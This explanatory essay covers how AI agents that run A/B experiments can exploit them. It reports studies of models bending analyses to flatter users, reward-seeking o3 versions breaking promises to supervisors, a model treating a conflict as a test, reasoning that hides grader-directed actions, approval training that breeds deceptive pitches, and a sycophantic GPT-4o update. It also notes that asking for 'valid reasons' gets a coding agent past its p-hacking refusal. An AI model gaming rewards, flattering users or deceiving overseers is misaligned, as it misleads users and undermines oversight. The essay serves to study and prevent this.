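Such signs are often missing. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents of AI scheming, tells its classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt, but adds that error becomes a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve. Assuming error is a sensible default for judging the agent, but it does not help decide whether to launch guest checkout, which is equally useless whatever made the agent drop day nine.

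### Separating incompetence from flattery

*Intelligence Without Integrity* tested whether models that can find the right answer still change it to please the user. Fourteen models analysed simulated prices at 50 hospitals before and after mergers. The mergers raised prices in three of six departments, and the average increase across all six was 4.17% by the end. One prompt asked the model to determine the effect, another said the user wanted to show that prices rose, and a third said the user wanted to show that they did not. The study collected 2,160 responses, including those for a version of the data relabelled as shops.

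The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt generally changed their estimates most when the user wanted to show no effect. Incompetence cannot explain this, because the same models were more accurate on the same data when the user expressed no preference.

The prompts also told the models to use the data "to show this effect", so some of the change may be obedience rather than flattery. The models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the newest. In the immigration study described earlier, newer models resisted a stated opinion. Subtler requests may still work, because according to Daley and colleagues, other researchers have found that asking for valid reasons to remove data, as one Meta user did, can get around a coding agent's refusal to p-hack.

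### The argument that agents will exploit experiments

The argument for expecting agents to exploit experiments has five premises:

1. The company rewards the agent for wins.
2. The agent can influence the measurement.
3. Some route to a win does not improve the product.
4. That route is easier than real improvement.
5. The company's checks miss it.

If all five hold, an agent that tries enough changes will probably end up taking that route, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Selection can produce the same outcome if the company keeps whatever wins and the agent builds on what the company keeps.

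**Rewards.** The first premise holds in a weak form for the published systems. YouTube prompts its agents to maximise named live metrics in order of importance. AgentX uses A/B results as its "authoritative reward signal" and stores the verdicts to guide later ideas. It also rewrites its agents' instructions, but accepts a new version only if an AI evaluator scores it higher on replayed tasks. Wins therefore influence what the agent tries next, but the underlying language model stays fixed. This could change, because *AgentX* lists training foundation models among the uses of the system's records.

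YouTube's agent can rewrite the reward used to train its ranking model, which is the formula that sets which outcomes the model favours. It cannot redefine the live metrics engineers use to judge the change, so a badly chosen reward does not automatically count as a success. Wang and colleagues score new rewards by a separate measure, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time. If they used the model's prediction error instead, the agent could succeed by writing a reward that is easier to predict, since a model trained to predict only clicks has a smaller error than one trained to predict both clicks and satisfaction.

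AgentX has some influence over the analysis. If data are missing, it may shorten or shift the observation window, and it chooses among several statistical methods depending on what past data are available. Suppose the shop plans to analyse days 8 to 14, but day 14 is missing. The agent could use days 8 to 13 or days 7 to 13. If it calculated both and kept the better result, the share of useless changes that pass as improvements would rise from 2.5% to about 3.4%. The increase is small, and AgentX records the window and method with each verdict, so a reviewer can see what it chose. Neither the YouTube paper nor *AgentX* reports that an agent abused these powers.

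A live test at Meta supports the third premise, although engineers rather than an agent ran it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a chatbot to be helpful and safe and to attract "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to a reply. In an A/B test with about a million prompts per group, the version trained most strongly to attract hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score had fallen by 16% in offline tests. It had also begun to add unnecessary goodbyes, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

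The increase in hearts is unlikely to be chance. The calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person can send many, but the variance would have to be about nine times as large for the result to lose significance. The goodbyes explain little of the increase. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, so raising their share by two percentage points should increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which some users may prefer. The test therefore shows that a measure can rise while helpfulness falls, but not that the whole gain was worthless.

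Whether a false gain is easier to produce than a real one depends on the product. A new website with a broken payment button has room for large real gains. In a mature product, real gains are rare and small, such as AgentX's average of 0.07% in app time. An error can easily produce a larger false gain, like the 3.2% from the page that loaded slowly on old phones.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that offline tests generally looked good and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three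 days after completing the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on New York Times reporting, adds that the version had become the favourite because users returned more often.

People made this decision despite a warning. A check can detect a problem and still fail if people give more weight to a good A/B result than to the warning. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies that choose models by A/B results optimise them for keeping users, whether or not anyone sets that goal.

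Each of the five premises has support from at least one real system, but none of these sources documents an experimentation agent for which all of them hold. The argument is a reason to expect exploitation under certain conditions, and a company can use it to work out how to prevent exploitation. For example, taking away the agent's access to the measurement would remove much of the influence described in the second premise.

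### Reward-seeking learned in training

The first premise is stronger if a model has already learned to pursue high scores before a company gives it any experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) investigated an incident in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. The incident showed that agents can work hard to raise their score instead of doing the intended task.

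This tendency is hard to measure by watching a model work. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when the grader, the process that assigns scores, scores it highly. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves users and a model that serves the grader behave identically.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

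| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what the grader appeared to reward. Across 14 other coding evaluations, the later versions also followed the grader's apparent preferences more on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

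These o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the released product. The effect also varied between tasks, and nobody has yet applied the method to an agent that runs A/B tests. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in a deployed system as a possible grader, so an experiment dashboard could plausibly be one too, but this is a hypothesis.

The shop's third rerun, in which it changes the scoring rule, could also give false reassurance. In the same study, when a prompt gave the grader and the user conflicting preferences, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code the user preferred. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through training. The model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal reward-seeking either. In tests designed to detect it, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32%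 of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

### Winning by misleading users

A change can also win because it misleads the people in the test. Suppose the shoe shop's agent adds a message saying that only two pairs are left, when the warehouse has hundreds. Conversion rises from 5.0% to 5.4%. Visitors are assigned at random, the agent analyses one planned metric once, and a repeat on new visitors confirms the gain. The statistics are sound and more people did buy shoes, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the shop had become better for its customers.

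*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how training for an audience's approval affects honesty. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained each model on the winning pitches. One variant also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. The researchers ran similar experiments with election messages and social media posts, then used GPT-4o to flag harmful content in new messages.

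| Model and task | Gain in head-to-head wins | Type of content flagged | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

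All these figures come from the variant that also learned from comments. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and content type, even though the prompts told the models to remain truthful. Only disinformation in the last row fell.

The paper's headline result, a 6.3% increase in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, combines figures from two training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the other raised sales by 5.9% and misrepresentation by 14.0%. The absolute increase in misrepresentation was also small, at about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Even if each of those had turned an even contest into a certain win, together they would have added less than 0.2 percentage points to the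 sales gain. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the misrepresentation GPT-4o flagged.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that optimising for approval can make a model less truthful as a side effect, even when the falsehoods contribute little to its success. The gain in persuasion extended beyond simulated customers. People compared pitches from Llama before and after training and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%), though they were not spending their own money.

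Later outcomes may expose a deceptive change. If customers return 10% of the shoe shop's ordinary orders but 20% of orders placed after seeing the false message, the share of visitors who buy and keep their shoes falls from 4.50% to 4.32%. But many returns would arrive after the two-week test, and if customers keep shoes they would not otherwise have bought, the harm may never show up in sales figures.

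Taking away the agent's access to the data would not prevent this, because the agent affects the measurement through the product itself. Someone has to check the change as well as its result, in this case by comparing the message with the number of pairs in the warehouse.

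## Pre-registration for agents

Pre-registration means recording a test's hypothesis, metrics, duration and analysis before anyone sees an outcome. If the shoe shop has fixed in advance which days count, its agent can't drop day nine, whether through incompetence, flattery, an unplanned search or gaming.

A pre-registered plan fixes which test counts, so the p-value comes from an analysis that nobody chose for its result. The plan does not ensure that the hypothesis is good or that the metric is right. A shop could register a test of a false message that only two pairs of shoes are left, follow its plan exactly and confirm that the message raises conversion.

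### How well people keep to their plans

Human scientists have a poor record of following their pre-registered plans and disclosing departures from them. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 38 plans behind articles that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They could not check 11 of the plans, four because it was unclear which document was final and seven because basic details were missing, most often the statistical analysis. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans, one disclosed every departure and 24 had at least one undisclosed departure. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the exclusions. Some departures were trivial, so the figures don't show how many results were wrong.

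In medicine, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles, nearly all on clinical research. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, such as a measure or date that differed from the registered one. The estimate includes some disclosed changes and some studies registered late. Late registration is common. *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations* found that researchers had registered only 56% of 376 German studies in advance.

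Pre-registration seems to do little good without a complete analysis plan. Brodeur and Cook's *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. Registered and unregistered studies showed no meaningful difference, but registered studies with a complete analysis plan had significantly less p-hacking. Researchers who write complete plans may be more careful anyway, so the plans may not account for all of the difference.

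### A complete plan for guest checkout

The shop's plan could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Failure it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Letting visitors pay without an account raises the share who buy | Presenting a surprise, such as higher spending by tablet users, as the prediction |
| Unit of assignment | The visitor, with half assigned to each version; if the split has a p-value below 0.001, find the fault before reading any result | Counting five visits by one person as five independent results; overlooking a faulty split |
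| Primary metric | Share of assigned visitors who buy during the test, compared by a two-sided test at the 5% level | Reporting the best of 20 metrics |
| Guardrails and margins | Failed payments rise by less than 0.2 percentage points of visitors; pages load less than 0.1 seconds slower; both 95% intervals must lie within these margins | Deciding afterwards that some harm was small enough |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.5 percentage points, which requires 32,000 visitors per group | Running a test too small to detect a useful improvement |
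| Duration and stopping rule | 14 full days, then one analysis; stop early only if an anytime-valid test shows harm | Stopping at a lucky moment or extending a near miss |
| Exclusions | Staff, known bots, and any day on which the error log shows more than an hour of lost purchase records; a program without access to the results checks every day | Dropping a day because it was unfavourable |
| Launch rule | Launch if the lift is positive and significant and both guardrails hold; otherwise keep the current checkout | Treating an unclear result as a win |

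The shop's original test left open whether to launch, because the lift was significant but smaller than the designer had hoped. Under the launch rule, the shop launches if the guardrails hold. Under a stricter rule requiring a measured lift of at least 0.5 points, it would keep the old page. The stricter rule would also reject about half of all changes whose true lift is exactly 0.5 points. Both rules are defensible, but anyone who wants to launch can argue for the more lenient one once the result is known.

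A two-week effect may not last, and customers in one group may affect those in the other. The shop has to deal with both problems in the design of the test, because no field in the pre-registration form can fix them.

### Plans that software can enforce

The testing platform can run an agent's plan as a program and block anything else from running, whereas a person's plan is usually a document that colleagues may or may not compare with the final report.

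*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study that compares decision models with market prices, shows how such enforcement can work. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses, selection rules and corrections, then computed a hash of the plan, the settings and the analysis code. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. A lock on the test data checks the hash and logs every read. They could record later changes only in a dated log that accepts additions but no deletions.

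Enforcement can also control when people see results. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a research system in which the lead researcher cannot see final estimates before approving the method, so bypassing the commitment takes deliberate effort. Enforcement in *AgentX* is partial. Its monitoring agent takes its metrics, thresholds and time limits from the platform's configuration, and its instructions forbid it to change the experiment's parameters. These instructions are weaker than a technical block because they depend on the agent obeying them.

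Software that enforces pre-registration also has to be tested. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a program that was meant to block publication of any result without an earlier plan. Earlier versions of the paper described the program as a gate on the agent's paper-writing tool, but its code never matched calls to that tool.

The time stamp on a pre-registered plan should come from outside the team. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes an analysis that stops if a registered file has changed, but acknowledges that only a private repository records when the researchers froze the plan. For two experiments in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), the author submitted the plans to four public time-stamping services and a public registry. The program that ran each experiment would not start without a verified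 registration.

### What a registry has to hold

Agents can write plans as easily as they write analyses. If an agent files a flawless plan for each of 100 useless changes, two or three of the changes will still pass as improvements by chance. If the agent shows only the plans for those changes, it presents them as confirmed predictions, and readers never learn about the other 97 or so.

The registry therefore needs an entry for every test started, including those that crashed or that the agent abandoned. A company can achieve this more easily than a scientific field can, because its own platform assigns the users and can create the entry before assigning the first user. *LoopTitan* (2026) describes a similar rule for agents that train AI models. The system creates each record before the run gets any computing time, and the 482 published records include 31 failed or killed runs. *Can AI Scientists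 Change Their Minds?* (2026) explains that failures should be kept because a system can otherwise appear to improve simply by losing its difficult runs.

Reruns need a rule too, or an agent can repeat a test until it gets a favorable result. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one of 15 planned runs kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers recorded that they would treat the run as missing data if it failed again. It did, and they counted it as missing, although this removed the largest software project from their main comparison.

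An agent can also draft a plan after seeing the data, in which case the plan may just describe what the agent found. A plan is a pre-registration only if nobody read the outcomes before it was filed, so the registry has to record when each person and each agent first had access to the outcomes. In the template from *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, researchers confirm that data collection has not begun, which relies on their honesty. A platform can use its access log instead, provided nobody can reach the raw data by another route. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had instructions not to read the folders of earlier runs, but no access control enforced them.

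Amendments are sometimes necessary, for example when a payment provider changes its software halfway through a test. The registry should keep the old version, the new one, the reason and the time. Comparing that time with the access log shows whether the person or agent making the change could have known its effect on the result. If so, the new analysis is exploratory. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) is similarly strict, and calls itself exploratory because the freezing procedure its plan required was unfinished, even though the hypotheses had been recorded before anything was measured.

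Entries should also link to earlier tests of the same idea. Without these links, the fifth round of Kuaishou's A/B Agent would look like a single successful prediction. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* also asks how many versions the researcher tried before registering one. It allows staged plans, so an agent could commit to a rule such as "if pages load too slowly, compress the images and start a new test".

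### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Pre-registration works only if the results are not yet available when the agent registers its plan. An A/B test on next month's purchases meets this condition. But if the shop has a language model sort 10,000 old customer comments into satisfied and dissatisfied, the agent can run the analysis before registering it. It could try 20 prompts and then register the one that favours guest checkout.

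*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes that researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register the prompt, settings, analysis and a precise rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after registration. Nobody can try the analysis on that model beforehand, and a prompt tuned to one model often doesn't have the same effect on another.

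They tested this on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories, although neither day was lower on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a result as a false finding if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

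| Task | False findings on one model | Disappeared on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 58% to 84% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven combinations had produced a false finding on the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. These seven are also in the table. Six failures in seven are compatible with a true failure rate from about 49% to 97%.

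The diary result needs care because the threshold is lenient. A model that tossed a coin would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Across all models and settings, about 24% of valid results reached the threshold, compared with 27% of those where the same settings had reached it on the previous model. Tuning on one model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next, which is the protocol's purpose. But false findings still appeared about as often as they would have without tuning, so a real study would also need a significance test, which for 100 pairs would require the model to pick the second day at least 59% of the time. In the review task, some of the advantage did carry over, with corresponding rates of 12% and 26%.

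The protocol blocked at least 60% of false findings even when the researchers simulated someone choosing the most promising combination to register. It detected real effects about as often as a repeat on the same model did. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

Waiting without registering would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false finding with at least one of the 11 combinations. Someone who secretly registered all 11 could likewise have reported a false finding on those four models. Thomas and colleagues note that some registries block near-duplicate plans or eventually make every plan public. A company would need the complete registry described above.

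### Registered pilots in EviGraph

Some research agents already record predictions routinely. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses, runs experiments on machine-learning methods and writes papers. For each hypothesis, an agent must state what it expects to observe and what result would count against the hypothesis. A component called the Hypothesis Filter groups similar hypotheses and designs a small pilot experiment for each group. After the pilots, it compares the recorded predictions with the results and selects the best-supported group for a full experiment.

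This stops an agent from rewriting a prediction to fit the pilot, but the pilots can be very small. In the example that Ren and colleagues describe, the filter chose between two groups after testing each on 10 news articles. If one method were right 80% of the time and the other 70%, the worse method would score higher in about 22% of comparisons this size, assuming independent samples. The system may also design another pilot if the evidence is insufficient. The pilot records stay outside the graph that links each claim in the paper to its evidence, so someone who checks only the graph would not see the rejected groups.

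The system can also rewrite a hypothesis after the full experiment. In the same example, a checking agent found that the hypothesis did not match the intended research gap, and the system regenerated the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim. A rewritten hypothesis counts as a prediction only if the system then tests it on data it has not used.

Ren and colleagues report that the research records supported 38% of the claims in EviGraph's papers, compared with 27% for the best competing system. They did not test the system without its recorded predictions, so the comparison doesn't show whether pre-registration contributed to the improvement.

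### Does a plan make the agent useless?

Gunsilius and colleagues object that fully specifying an analysis in advance would "limit the flexibility that makes coding agents useful". An agent that may only run a registered comparison cannot discover that tablet users behave differently or that a metric counts some purchases twice. They say splitting the data is similarly restrictive, and propose correcting p-values afterwards instead.

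Only the test that decides the launch needs a plan, though the objection is right about plans that cover everything an agent does. One way to let the agent do the rest of its work without a plan is to split the data into exploration and confirmation sets, as suggested earlier for metric shopping. The platform should split the data at random by customer and lock the confirmation set until the agent has filed its plan.

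Splitting the data reduces statistical power. If the shop splits the data from its two-week test in half, the chance of detecting a true lift of 0.5 points falls from about 80% with all the data to 52% with the second half. If it gives the agent only a fifth of the visitors to explore, the chance is about 72%, but the agent is more likely to miss a pattern or mistake noise for one. Both parts also come from the same two weeks and the same software. A recording fault that favours guest checkout would affect both, so checking the result on the second part would not reveal the error.

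Alternatively, the agent can explore all the data from the first test and confirm its best idea in a new test. This keeps the full power of both tests, and the new test covers different weeks. It requires another two weeks and about 64,000 visitors, but only when the agent has found something worth confirming. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that confirming surprising discoveries this way makes them more credible. Writing the second plan takes little effort, since the agent can draft it from its own analysis code.

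The objection is therefore weaker for A/B tests than for the economic research Gunsilius and colleagues have in mind, because the shop gets new visitors every day, while an economist cannot rerun a past minimum-wage increase. The objection is stronger for events such as a one-off holiday sale. If the agent finds an unexpected pattern in the sale data and the shop held none of the data back, the agent can apply a correction after the fact or treat the finding as an idea to test at the next sale.

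## Guardrail metrics

The shoe shop's pre-registered plan includes two guardrail metrics, failed payments and page speed. A change need not improve a guardrail metric, but it must not worsen the metric by more than a stated margin. Guest checkout could raise conversion but also cause more payments to fail, which a test that measured only conversion would miss.

*Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained*, published by PostHog, which sells testing software, describes an Airbnb team that tried to increase bookings by leaving out the house rules at checkout. Bookings rose, but review ratings fell. Airbnb built its guardrail system because each team pursues its own goals and may not notice the harm a change does to other teams' goals (InfoQ, 2021). An agent with one target metric may miss such harm in much the same way.

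A guardrail metric must not get too much worse, whereas the primary metric has to improve. Guardrails also differ from data-quality checks, such as the test for sample ratio mismatch. If failed payments rise too much, the shop has learned something about guest checkout and keeps the old page. If the split between the groups is wrong, the shop must repair the test before it can draw any conclusion. Microsoft recommends computing a core set of metrics, including guardrails and data-quality checks, for every experiment on a product. This also prevents an employee or agent who wants to launch a change from leaving out an inconvenient guardrail.

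### Showing that any harm is small

The simplest rule blocks a change only if a guardrail metric gets significantly worse. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes this as shipping a feature "if there is no evidence of harm". A small test seldom produces evidence of harm, even when the harm is real. Suppose payments fail for 1.0% of the shop's visitors, and guest checkout raises this to 1.4%. A test with 3,200 visitors per group would find no significant harm about 69% of the time. Failed payments are also rarer than purchases, so a test can be large enough to detect a gain in sales but too small to detect the harm.

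A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof: the change passes only if the data rule out harm larger than the margin. For a metric where higher is better, the condition is

lower confidence limit of the effect > −margin

A rise in failed payments is bad, so the upper limit of the rise must be below the shop's margin of 0.2 percentage points.

| Visitors per group | Failed payments, control and treatment | Rise in points, with 95% interval | Significant harm? | Passes the margin? |
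|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 32 and 40 | 0.25 (−0.27 to 0.77) | No | No |
| 32,000 | 320 and 352 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) | No | No |
| 32,000 | 320 and 330 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.19) | No | Yes |
| 320,000 | 3,200 and 3,520 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) | Yes | Yes |

The smallest test shows no significant harm, but its data are compatible with a rise of 0.77 points, almost four times the margin the shop decided in advance to tolerate. In the largest test, guest checkout clearly makes more payments fail, but the increase is smaller than that margin.

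According to Spotify, its teams commonly start with the simpler rule because non-inferiority tests require more planning, and they are ready for more advanced settings after a few months. A non-inferiority test needs a chosen margin for each metric and has to be large enough.

### Several metrics, one decision

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* sets out how the music service Spotify turns many results into one decision. Spotify's rule recommends shipping a change only if all of these conditions hold:

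- At least one success metric improves significantly.
- Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
- No success, guardrail or other monitored metric gets significantly worse.
- No data-quality test finds a problem.

For example, a team that wants people to play more music might use minutes of music as its success metric and minutes of podcasts as a guardrail, to check that music does not simply replace podcasts. It might also monitor the share of users whose app crashes, a metric that requires no margin.

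Success metrics and guardrails need different corrections for multiple testing. A useless change can look successful if just one success metric improves by chance, so Spotify applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of success metrics. The correction doesn't count guardrails, because a change must pass all of them and each extra one makes passing harder.

Good changes can fail too, however. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, all ten pass it in only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of tests. With G guardrails and an accepted risk β of missing a good change, each success and guardrail metric therefore needs a power of

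1 − β ÷ (G + 1)

The shop's plan did not account for this. It called for 32,000 visitors per group, enough to detect a lift in conversion, but at that size a harmless change passes the failed-payments guardrail only about 72% of the time. Even if page speed always passed, a real lift of half a percentage point would lead to a launch in about 58% of tests, assuming the conversion and failed-payments results are independent. With two guardrails and β at 0.2, each metric needs 93% power. For failed payments, that takes about 59,000 visitors per group, or nearly four weeks instead of two.

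The tests for declines and data quality can also block a good change by mistake. If their combined false-alarm risk is α₋, the required power rises to

1 − (β − α₋) ÷ [(1 − α₋) × (G + 1)]

The paper checks these corrections in 100,000 simulated tests per scenario, with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks. These are the results when all the metrics are independent:

| Correction | Useless changes shipped | Good changes shipped |
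|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 26% |
| Significance level divided by all ten success and guardrail metrics | 1.6% | 32% |
| Spotify's corrections | 4.2% | 86% |

The 4.7% figure understates the risk of the uncorrected rule. At least one success metric improved significantly in 22.7% of tests of useless changes, but underpowered guardrails and false alarms then blocked most of these changes. When the five guardrails nearly always moved together, they blocked fewer of them, and the uncorrected rule shipped 11.3% of useless changes.

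In a separate explanation, Spotify says the power correction maintains the ability to detect regressions. That is misleading for non-inferiority tests, because their significance level limits the risk of passing a harmful change, while the extra power makes harmless changes less likely to fail.

Companies differ widely in how often guardrails stop a change. Spotify's *Confidence blog* reported in August 2026 that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. Without corrections, a rate this high could come mostly from false alarms, because 40% of useless changes in the simulation showed a significant decline in at least one of the ten success and guardrail metrics. With Spotify's corrections, only 3.5% did. Most of the 42% are therefore probably real declines if Spotify applied the corrections throughout, although the blog also promotes testing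 software that Spotify sells. According to PostHog, Airbnb's guardrails flag only about 25 of its thousands of experiments a month, and 80% of the flagged experiments still go ahead after people discuss them.

### YouTube's limit in the prompt

The agent that ranks candidates for live tests at YouTube receives its guardrails as text. Wang and colleagues' published prompt includes the line "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%", with a placeholder for the metric's name. The prompt doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the upper end of its confidence interval. If a test shows a rise of 0.8% with an interval from 0.2% to 1.4%, the candidate passes only if the limit applies to the estimate.

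The language model has to apply this limit while it ranks candidates by other metrics, and nothing in the prompt guarantees that it will. The prompt for the offline agent, which invents the candidates, contains no guardrails. Engineers review the final metrics and could catch a violation. However, the paper's tables of live results include only the two metrics the system tried to improve, not the guardrail, so readers cannot check whether the launched changes stayed within the limit.

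### AgentX's composite score

Kuaishou's AgentX gives each business area, such as live streaming or advertising, its own guardrails, and adds a few stability metrics that apply across areas. *AgentX* explains that the system combines several business objectives into one lifetime-value score. A decline in a single guardrail automatically blocks a change only if the harm is severe. Moderate harm sends the change to human review, where a large enough gain can still get it approved. Some metrics are only monitored.

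The AgentX Team avoids vetoes on single metrics mainly because noise would make them block too many good changes. This concern is reasonable, because if ten independent guardrails each had a 2.5% chance of showing a false significant decline, 22% of harmless changes would trigger at least one. A veto on any negative estimate would block nearly all harmless changes. The team also argues that thresholds should alert people to a risk and leave them to judge whether the gain justifies it.

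Spotify deals with the same noise by correcting its thresholds and collecting more data. This keeps each margin a real limit, but the tests need more traffic, which is scarce when 60 of them run at once. A composite score needs less data because it doesn't have to reach a conclusion on each metric separately. But it lets a gain in one metric offset a loss in another, and whoever chooses the weights decides how large a gain makes up for a given loss.

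AgentX's instructions are stricter when an experiment covers both the main Kuaishou app and its sister app, Kuaishou Nebula. In that case, the monitoring agent's prompt rules out a verdict of "keep" if there is a guardrail violation on either app.

The team's example of the ranking change that favoured shared and replayed videos shows why the rule needs published numbers. In the first version, several measures of variety in people's recommendations fell slightly. For the second version, the paper reports that "user-experience guardrails remained stable" but gives no margins or intervals, so a reader cannot tell whether the test ruled out a meaningful decline or merely failed to find one.

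### A/B Agent's penalty

Kuaishou's A/B Agent scores each tested strategy by subtracting guardrail losses from gains. Jiang and colleagues define the score as

U = Σ wⱼ × ρⱼ × Δⱼ − λ × Σ wₖ × max(0, −ρₖ × Δₖ)

The first sum covers the core metrics, and the second covers the guardrail metrics. Δ is the measured change in a metric, w is its importance, ρ is a confidence weight between 0 and 1, and λ sets how heavily losses count. An improvement in a guardrail metric adds nothing to the score.

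Suppose sales rise by 4%, one guardrail metric falls by 1%, all the weights are 1 and λ is 2. The score is 4 − 2 × 1 = 2, so the strategy counts as an improvement. A hard limit of 0.5% on the guardrail loss would block it.

Suppose the guardrail measurement is noisy and gets a confidence weight of 0.3. The 1% loss then counts as 0.3%, and the score rises to 4 − 2 × 0.3 = 3.4. If the company applied its 0.5% limit to the adjusted loss, the strategy would pass that too. Discounting noisy measurements is prudent for gains, but for losses it makes a strategy look safer because the company knows less about it. In a non-inferiority test, by contrast, more noise widens the confidence interval and makes it harder for the strategy to pass.

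The paper also describes guardrails as hard constraints. Before a live test, the system removes strategies that violate critical constraints, however well they score otherwise. This check depends on predictions because nobody has yet measured the strategies' effects. After the test, guardrail violations can end the search. Jiang and colleagues don't give the limits or the value of λ, so it is unclear how large a measured loss the system would accept.

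Their live results show how much a margin can add:

| Guardrail | Change in round 1 | Change in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | −0.07% (−0.20 to 0.07) | +0.08% (−0.08 to 0.23) |
| Live-stream sales | −1.25% (−2.60 to 0.11) | +0.81% (−0.43 to 2.05) |
| Sales across the platform | −0.36% (−1.04 to 0.33) | +0.19% (−0.38 to 0.76) |
| Orders across the platform | +0.05% (−0.21 to 0.31) | +0.29% (−0.01 to 0.59) |

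None of the declines in round 1 is significant, but the data are compatible with a 2.6% loss of live-stream sales. With a margin of 0.5%, round 1 would fail on both sales metrics and round 5 would pass on all four. If these are 95% intervals, round 5 is good evidence that none of the guardrails fell by more than 0.5%, though it does not establish that they improved. With a margin of 0.25%, round 5 would fail on both sales metrics, so the company has to set the margin before it sees the results.

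The penalty formula also separates the two rounds, scoring round 1 at −2.2 and round 5 at +4.8 with unit weights, full confidence, λ at 2 and merchandise value as the only core metric. It can therefore reject a strategy with a positive sales estimate, but only if the measured losses are large enough and the confidence weights do not shrink them too much.

### The GPT-4o launch

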